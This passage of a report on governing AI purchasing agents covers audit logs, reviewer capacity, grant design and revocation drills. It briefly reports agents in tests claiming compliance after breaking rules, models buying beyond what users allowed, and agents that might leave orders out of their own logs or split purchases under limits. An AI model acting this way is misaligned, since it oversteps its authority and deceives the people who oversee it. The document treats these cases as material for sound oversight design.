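The auditor may be unable to tell whether an agent acted at all. A survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). If the purchasing agent had used an employee's account, the log would show that the employee had bought the toner.

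Even when each agent has its own identity, the record of which agent delegated to which can be missing. Surapani and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo. That agent passes the job to a subagent, which charges $847 to the user's card. The user should be able to trace the charge through both agents to the original request, but the researchers found no standard way for the subagent's credential to carry that chain. Because the credential is valid, the payment service would have no reason to question the charge.

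One remedy is to have every log entry point to the entry for the request that caused it, as in the sample log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the system that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these trails connected. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company holds only its own logs.

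A complete chain also has to end with a specific person. Only 15% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. A signature on a grant proves only that someone used the head of facilities' key, not that she understood what the agent would do with the grant.

An audit is also weak if it relies on the agent's own account. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) advises auditors to check a trading agent's explanation against the recorded trades. The purchasing agent might write that the toner was "required for branch setup" when the delivery address shows otherwise. This caution is justified because some agents in the *Unfinished-Bench* tests broke a rule and then claimed to have followed it.

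Signing an agent's log doesn't guarantee that the log is complete or accurate. Zhao cites a test in which researchers left out or invented 28 log entries. When the agent's own harness kept the log, a hash chain, which links entries so that later changes are detectable, flagged none of them. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

Using an argument like the one Liu and colleagues used for revocation, Zhao also proves that this limit applies to any method that reads only the agent's records. If the agent placed an unauthorised order and left it out of the log, the log would look the same as if there had been no order, but a bank statement would reveal it. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the agent's team can't alter them.

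Sometimes the orders are on record but the grant in force when they were placed isn't. Suppose the head of facilities added toner to the branch-office list on 20 May and saved the new list over the old one. In July, the auditor would find toner on the list and clear an order that was a breach when the agent placed it. If the head of facilities had removed an item instead, the auditor could report a breach that never happened. The company should therefore keep every version of a grant, and of the rules that sort actions into classes, with its dates and the name of whoever changed it.

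Finally, the company may have all the records but nobody to read them. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that as agents work faster, checking their work becomes the bottleneck. Their software groups the raw records into larger steps and links each of the agent's claims to the actions and files that support it, so a reviewer can start with a claim and open only the relevant records.

An AI system could read some of the records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes one that sorts records it can't change and drafts findings for a person to approve. That person should check the cited records rather than the AI system's summary, because people tend to accept a machine's conclusion. In figures Anthropic published in March, Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, so a company shouldn't assume that its auditor will be less inclined to approve what an AI system drafts.

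### How many organisations can audit their agents

In an October survey reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 49% of organisations said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the same survey, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. That 70% could include organisations that dropped approval for only a few routine decisions.

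The figures come from an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, reported in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells security products, so it benefits from a worrying result. But the respondents had a reason to overstate their control, and nobody tested their answers. When asked a more general question, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data. The gap between 84% and 49% suggests that many respondents hadn't thought about individual actions until they read the narrower question.

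In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of organisations said they had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, rising to 46% in finance. Asking about experience is more informative than asking about general confidence, but the other 60% would include any organisations that had never tried to reconstruct anything.

Other surveys suggest that the weakest point is identifying who was responsible. In a January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, more than two thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The survey had 228 responses, and the company Aembit paid for it and helped write the questions. Surapani and colleagues cite another survey, by the Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

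GAO's purchase-card audits give stronger evidence because GAO chose the transactions and asked agencies to produce the documents. A company could run the same kind of test on itself by picking 20 of its agent's actions at random and asking staff to find the grant that authorized each one.

### How much to log

The obvious response to these gaps is to record more. The Singapore Consensus calls on developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Such a log would help an auditor work out why the purchasing agent was looking for toner. But it could also contain everything the agent read, including the email about a colleague's back operation. Surapani and colleagues warn that complete logs are attractive targets for attackers, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redacting them, keeping them for a limited time, or storing only summaries.

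Zhao would have independent systems record only the fields that the auditor's rule requires. For example, the mail server can store a hash of an attachment, a short code that changes if the file does. The auditor can then confirm that the agent sent the approved floor plan, even though the log doesn't contain the plan. A hash can't show whether the agent followed a rule such as "don't disclose personal details", because the auditor has to read the email to check that. The company therefore has to keep some sensitive content for a while or accept that nobody can audit the rule.

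Computing time is a weak argument against logging. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storing and searching the records is a larger burden, since one job may involve dozens of tool calls and thousands of documents, and the auditor's time is a larger burden still.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses and 2 August 2028 for those in certain regulated products. An agent that buys office supplies is probably not high-risk. Even where the duty applies, Zhao points out, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could keep automatic logs and still be unable to show that its agent stayed within a grant.

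For most purchases, an entry like the one for the toner is enough, and the company can keep it for as long as it keeps its other financial records. It could save the agent's full working only for orders that nobody can undo and requests that the system refused. It could let only the auditor see this working and delete it once she has finished.

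## Choosing and combining units for a purchasing agent

An auditor can only check an agent against the grant the company chose to write, so the company needs a way to choose well. The choice is easier for one kind of work than for a whole agent, because buying printer paper and changing a supplier's bank details have little in common. For each kind of work, the company can ask five questions in this order:

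1. Can it list the effects in advance? If so, it can consider a class grant. If not, it needs a task grant with a plan that someone approves. An agent-wide grant is enough only if the company could afford to lose everything the agent can reach.
2. Can anyone reverse the effects? If so, the agent can act without asking. If not, a person should approve the particular order or plan, or do the job themselves.
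3. Does the work end? If so, a task grant suits it, because the permission can end at the same time. Recurring work suits a class grant with an expiry date.
4. Can the company measure the result before harm spreads? If so, an outcome grant is reasonable. If not, the company should use the outcome only to review the work.
5. How many decisions can people review well? If the earlier answers require more approvals than that, the company can group orders into plans or widen the class of cheap, returnable ones.

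The company has to list the effects first because it can't judge whether an effect is reversible before thinking of it. The question about reviewers comes last because a busy company that started there might let the agent change bank details just because nobody had time to do it.

*Agent Authority* (Bradshaw, 2026), a guide for companies, considers an agent still a prototype if its team can't describe the irreversible action it might take. Like Surapani and colleagues, Bradshaw recommends human approval for actions that move money. That rule would cover every purchase, so a purchasing agent needs a spending threshold below which it can buy without approval.

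The company should set that threshold itself, because agents are poor judges of when to ask. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 16 models shopping cases that mostly differed in one respect, such as whether the buyer could return the item. Fifteen participants played the buyer and chose the most they would allow: no purchase, a purchase after confirmation, or an automatic purchase. The models often went further than the participants allowed, even after reporting that important product information was missing. The models' instructions encouraged them to buy by saying that the buyer didn't want unnecessary interruptions, but a company's instructions might well do the same.

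The 15 people also disagreed with each other. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 79%, but what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A manager could similarly sort 40 past orders to get a first draft of the company's threshold, and should do so separately for stationery and furniture. An accuracy of 79% is too low for the program to set limits without a person checking them.

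### How many decisions people can review

The U.S. Army limits the workload of officials who review its purchase cards. One official may normally be responsible for at most seven card accounts, and must be able to review every transaction thoroughly and certify the bill within five business days. An office that wants to exceed the limit must report the number of transactions and the time the official has to review them. A company could ask for the same two figures before it adds another kind of approval.

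Reviewers' habits can also change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. But approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient toward all code.

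Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching a set number of reviews. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the result is a reason to test reviewers but doesn't establish what share of actions they should review.

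### A month of purchases

Suppose the company extends its agent from office supplies to all its purchasing. Every figure in this example is invented, including the 21 working days in the month and the two working days staff need to notice a fault and stop the agent.

| Kind of work | Number a month | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, up to $500 | 1,700 | $120 | $204,000 |
| Medium orders, over $500 and up to $5,000 | 260 | $1,800 | $468,000 |
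| Large orders, over $5,000 | 40 | $20,000 | $800,000 |
| New suppliers | 25 | None | None |
| Changes to suppliers' bank details | 10 | None | None |

The company spends $1,472,000 in total. Small orders make up 85% of orders but only 14% of spending, while the 40 large orders make up 54% of spending.

A purchasing manager reviews the agent's requests. She has two hours a day for this and needs ten minutes for a careful decision, so she can make about 12 decisions a day. The company considers five designs:

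| Design | Decisions for people | Money exposed before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2,035 a month, or about 97 a day | Whatever the reviewers miss |
| Agent-wide grant | None | About $140,000 of ordinary spending, with no upper bound |
| 40 purchase plans | About 2 a day | $147,200, if four average plans are open and unspent |
| Class grant for orders up to $500, capped at $15,000 a day | 335 a month, or about 16 a day | $30,000, plus orders in flight |
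| Outcome grant | One review a month | The month's budget of $1,472,000 |

Approving everything would take the review time of eight purchasing managers. If one person did it all, with the fatigue in Turan's simulation and a capacity of 25, they would catch only about 57% of the bad orders.

The $140,000 figure for the agent-wide grant is what the agent normally spends in two days. A faulty agent could spend far more, because nothing in the grant would stop it.

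If plans were the only unit of delegation, each would have to cover about 50 orders, along with any new suppliers and changes of bank details. Nobody can predict most of the small orders, so the plans would soon contain entries such as "miscellaneous supplies", which permit a class of purchases without the limits of a class grant.

The class grant puts the least money at risk. Small orders average about $9,700 a day, so the $15,000 cap leaves room for busy days. But this design requires 16 decisions a day from a manager who has time for 12.

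The outcome grant fails on the fourth question, because the company learns the month's total cost only after the agent has spent the money.

### Combining the units

The five questions have different answers for each kind of work, so the company can use more than one unit:

| Kind of work | Why it differs | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | The company can list the permitted purchases, return the goods and expect the need to recur | A class grant |
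| Medium and large orders | Details emerge during the work, many orders are final, and each job ends | A task grant for each plan |
| New suppliers | A bad choice can affect many later orders | The agent prepares the file and a person decides |
| Bank details | A wrong entry is easy to correct, but the money already sent may be gone | Only people make changes |
| The month's purchasing | Results arrive after the spending | Outcome measures for review |

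An agent-wide ceiling and off switch cover all of this work.

Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing, so a price limit would never block the change, but it can redirect every later payment to that supplier. Criminals exploit this in business email compromise, a fraud in which they pose by email as a supplier or colleague. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, lists $3 billion of losses from such fraud in 2025, and CyberScoop reports that most of it involved wire transfers. An agent that reads suppliers' emails is an obvious target. With only ten changes a month, an employee can confirm each one by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

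The agent can still do most of the preparation for new suppliers. Adam Markowitz, who runs the compliance company Drata, told Shao that one security review can involve 50 to 60 requirements. An agent can check the supplier's documents against these requirements and quote the passage that supports each conclusion. Drata sells such software, but linking each conclusion to its evidence is a good way to let a person check the review in ten minutes.

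The company groups the 300 medium and large orders into 40 plans. One plan might cover a machine, its spare parts and its delivery. The average plan is worth $31,700, so four open plans would total $126,800, which the company rounds up to a limit of $130,000. Two days of small orders add $30,000, for a total exposure of $160,000 plus any small orders in progress.

People make 75 decisions a month: 40 on plans, 25 on new suppliers and 10 on bank details. That is fewer than four a day. If a plan takes half an hour to review and the other decisions take ten minutes each, people spend about an hour and a quarter a day on this work.

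The combination exposes more money than the class grant and slightly more than the agent-wide grant's $140,000. But the agent-wide grant's exposure could exceed that figure, and a faulty agent with that grant could pay anyone. Under the combination, $130,000 of the exposed money can go only to named suppliers for listed items, though the agent could still order the wrong size of desk. The class grant exposes less only if the manager makes more careful decisions than she has time for.

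The payment example in *Provable Authority* combines limits in a similar way, and payments above $25,000 need a second approver. Its companion, *Provable Compliance* (2026), gives the agent's own limits as $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month for approved cloud services.

### The grant on one page

> The finance director gives this authority to version 4 of the purchasing agent from 1 January to 30 June. The purchasing manager owns the agent.
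>
> 1. **Ceiling:** The agent may commit at most $1.6 million in any 30 days, counting each commitment at its full value. Subagents share all its limits.
> 2. **Small orders:** On working days, the agent may order goods for up to $500 from approved suppliers without asking, if the supplier's signed terms allow returns for 14 days. Orders for the same need within 30 days count as one. These orders may total at most $15,000 in any 24 hours and may not include gift cards.
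> 3. **Other orders:** Every other order needs a purchase plan stating the items, suppliers, highest prices and last order date. The purchasing manager approves each plan, and the finance director must also approve any plan above $50,000. Open plans may total at most $130,000. A plan stays open until the ordering system matches every supplier's confirmation to it or someone cancels it.
> 4. **Reserved matters:** Only people may add suppliers, change bank details, sign contracts longer than a year or change this grant.
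> 5. **Checks:** The ordering system checks the current grant immediately before each commitment. If it can't, it refuses the order.
> 6. **Records:** The system logs every order, refusal and approval with the rule it relied on. The person who receives the goods confirms delivery.
> 7. **Review:** Each month, the finance team reports prices paid, late deliveries, returns and complaints. Good results don't widen this grant.
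> 8. **Ending:** The purchasing manager or the IT duty manager may stop one plan, all small orders or the whole agent. The purchasing manager takes over any open orders. The grant ends early if anyone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools.

Under rule 3, a plan's money stays tied up until the orders match, so an agent that places wrong orders can't keep starting new plans. With 40 plans a month and about four open at once, the agent and its suppliers have an average of two working days to complete each plan's orders. Slow suppliers would force the company to raise the $130,000 limit or delay some purchases.

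Bradshaw advises putting approval thresholds in the workflow, not just in a policy document. Some products already help with this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) describes cards from the financial technology company Mercury that decline any transaction outside the customer's chosen budget, merchants and spending categories, and the agent can't raise its own limit. Such a card could enforce part of rule 2, but the ordering system would still have to check the return period and combine orders for the same need.

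The company should also look for gaps between the rules. If rule 3 covered only "orders above $500", for example, no rule would cover a $300 order that the supplier won't take back. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon is previewing a service that turns plain-language rules into enforced limits and searches them for gaps and conflicts. Even if the search were perfect, the company would still have to judge whether $500 is a sensible limit.

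### Changing two assumptions

If staff needed ten working days instead of two to notice and stop a fault, small orders could expose $150,000 and the combination could expose $280,000. An agent-wide grant would expose about $701,000 of ordinary spending, and the total exposure would still have no upper bound.

The company would still choose the combination, because the class grant would need 16 decisions a day as before and plans still couldn't list the small orders. But the company should lower the daily cap on small orders to perhaps $11,000, which would reduce the combined exposure to $240,000. Checking a sample of small orders every day would help more, because it could shorten the ten days.

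Suppose the figure is two days again, but the company places only 60 medium orders a month instead of 260. The class grant then needs 135 approvals a month, or between six and seven a day. The purchasing manager has time for these, so the company should drop the plans and have her approve every order above $500 individually. This limits exposure to $30,000 plus any orders in flight, and she no longer has to judge several purchases at once.

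### A revocation drill

The two-day figure is a guess until the company tests it. Once a quarter, and whenever it connects the agent to a new ordering service, it can run a drill with a supplier who has agreed to take part:

1. Plant a harmless but obviously wrong small order, such as 40 boxes of staples that the supplier knows not to send. Time how long staff take to report it.
2. Give the agent a test plan. Have it reserve one item, schedule another order for the next day and pass the delivery to a subagent.
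3. Lower the plan's spending limit while the agent is still negotiating, and check whether the ordering system applies the new limit to the final order.
4. Revoke the plan. Try to confirm the reservation, run the scheduled order and use the subagent's permission. All three attempts should fail, while ordinary small orders continue.
5. Stop all small orders, then switch off the whole agent. Check that someone takes over its unfinished orders.
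6. Ask the supplier what it received, and compare its answer with the company's records.

Step 3 comes from Reid and colleagues' example of a company that mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, during which the company corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before committing, and that marketplaces provide a cooling-off period.

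The company should vary when it revokes the plan. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that a task that is only proposed is often easy to discard, so a drill that revokes only new plans would test the easiest case.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, would record when a revocation happened, how long it took to spread, what the agent completed before then and what exposure remained. People would treat a revocation that took longer than the declared limit as an incident. The purchasing company should also update its grant. If staff took four days to notice the staples and another day to stop the agent, the exposure from small orders is $75,000, not $30,000. If the supplier can't determine whether it accepted an order, the company should record the result as "cannot tell" and fix the connection to that supplier before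 relying on it.

### Signs that the unit was wrong

A drill can show that the company is able to stop the agent, but everyday records are better at showing whether it chose the right unit:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many orders fall just below $500 | The agent is splitting purchases, or the limit doesn't fit ordinary needs | Investigate the orders before changing the limit |
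| The agent keeps asking to add items to approved plans | The company is approving plans before it knows what the job needs | Let the agent explore first, then approve its plan |
| Plans contain vague entries that recur every month | Recurring work is in a task grant | Move it to a class grant with its own limit |
| Staff order supplies that the agent has already bought | The class grant permits purchases without checking the need | Require a request from a named employee |
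| Nobody dares switch off the agent | Too many jobs depend on one agent | Divide the work among separate agents |
| Prices fall while returns and complaints rise | The agent is buying cheaply at the expense of quality | Set quality requirements for the goods |

Approvals also need monitoring. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the policy states. It recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

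The company could give the purchasing manager one such plan a month, perhaps one that orders 120 desks for an office of 12 people. If she approves it, the company should first check whether she has too many decisions to make or too little information in each plan. Telling her to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough.
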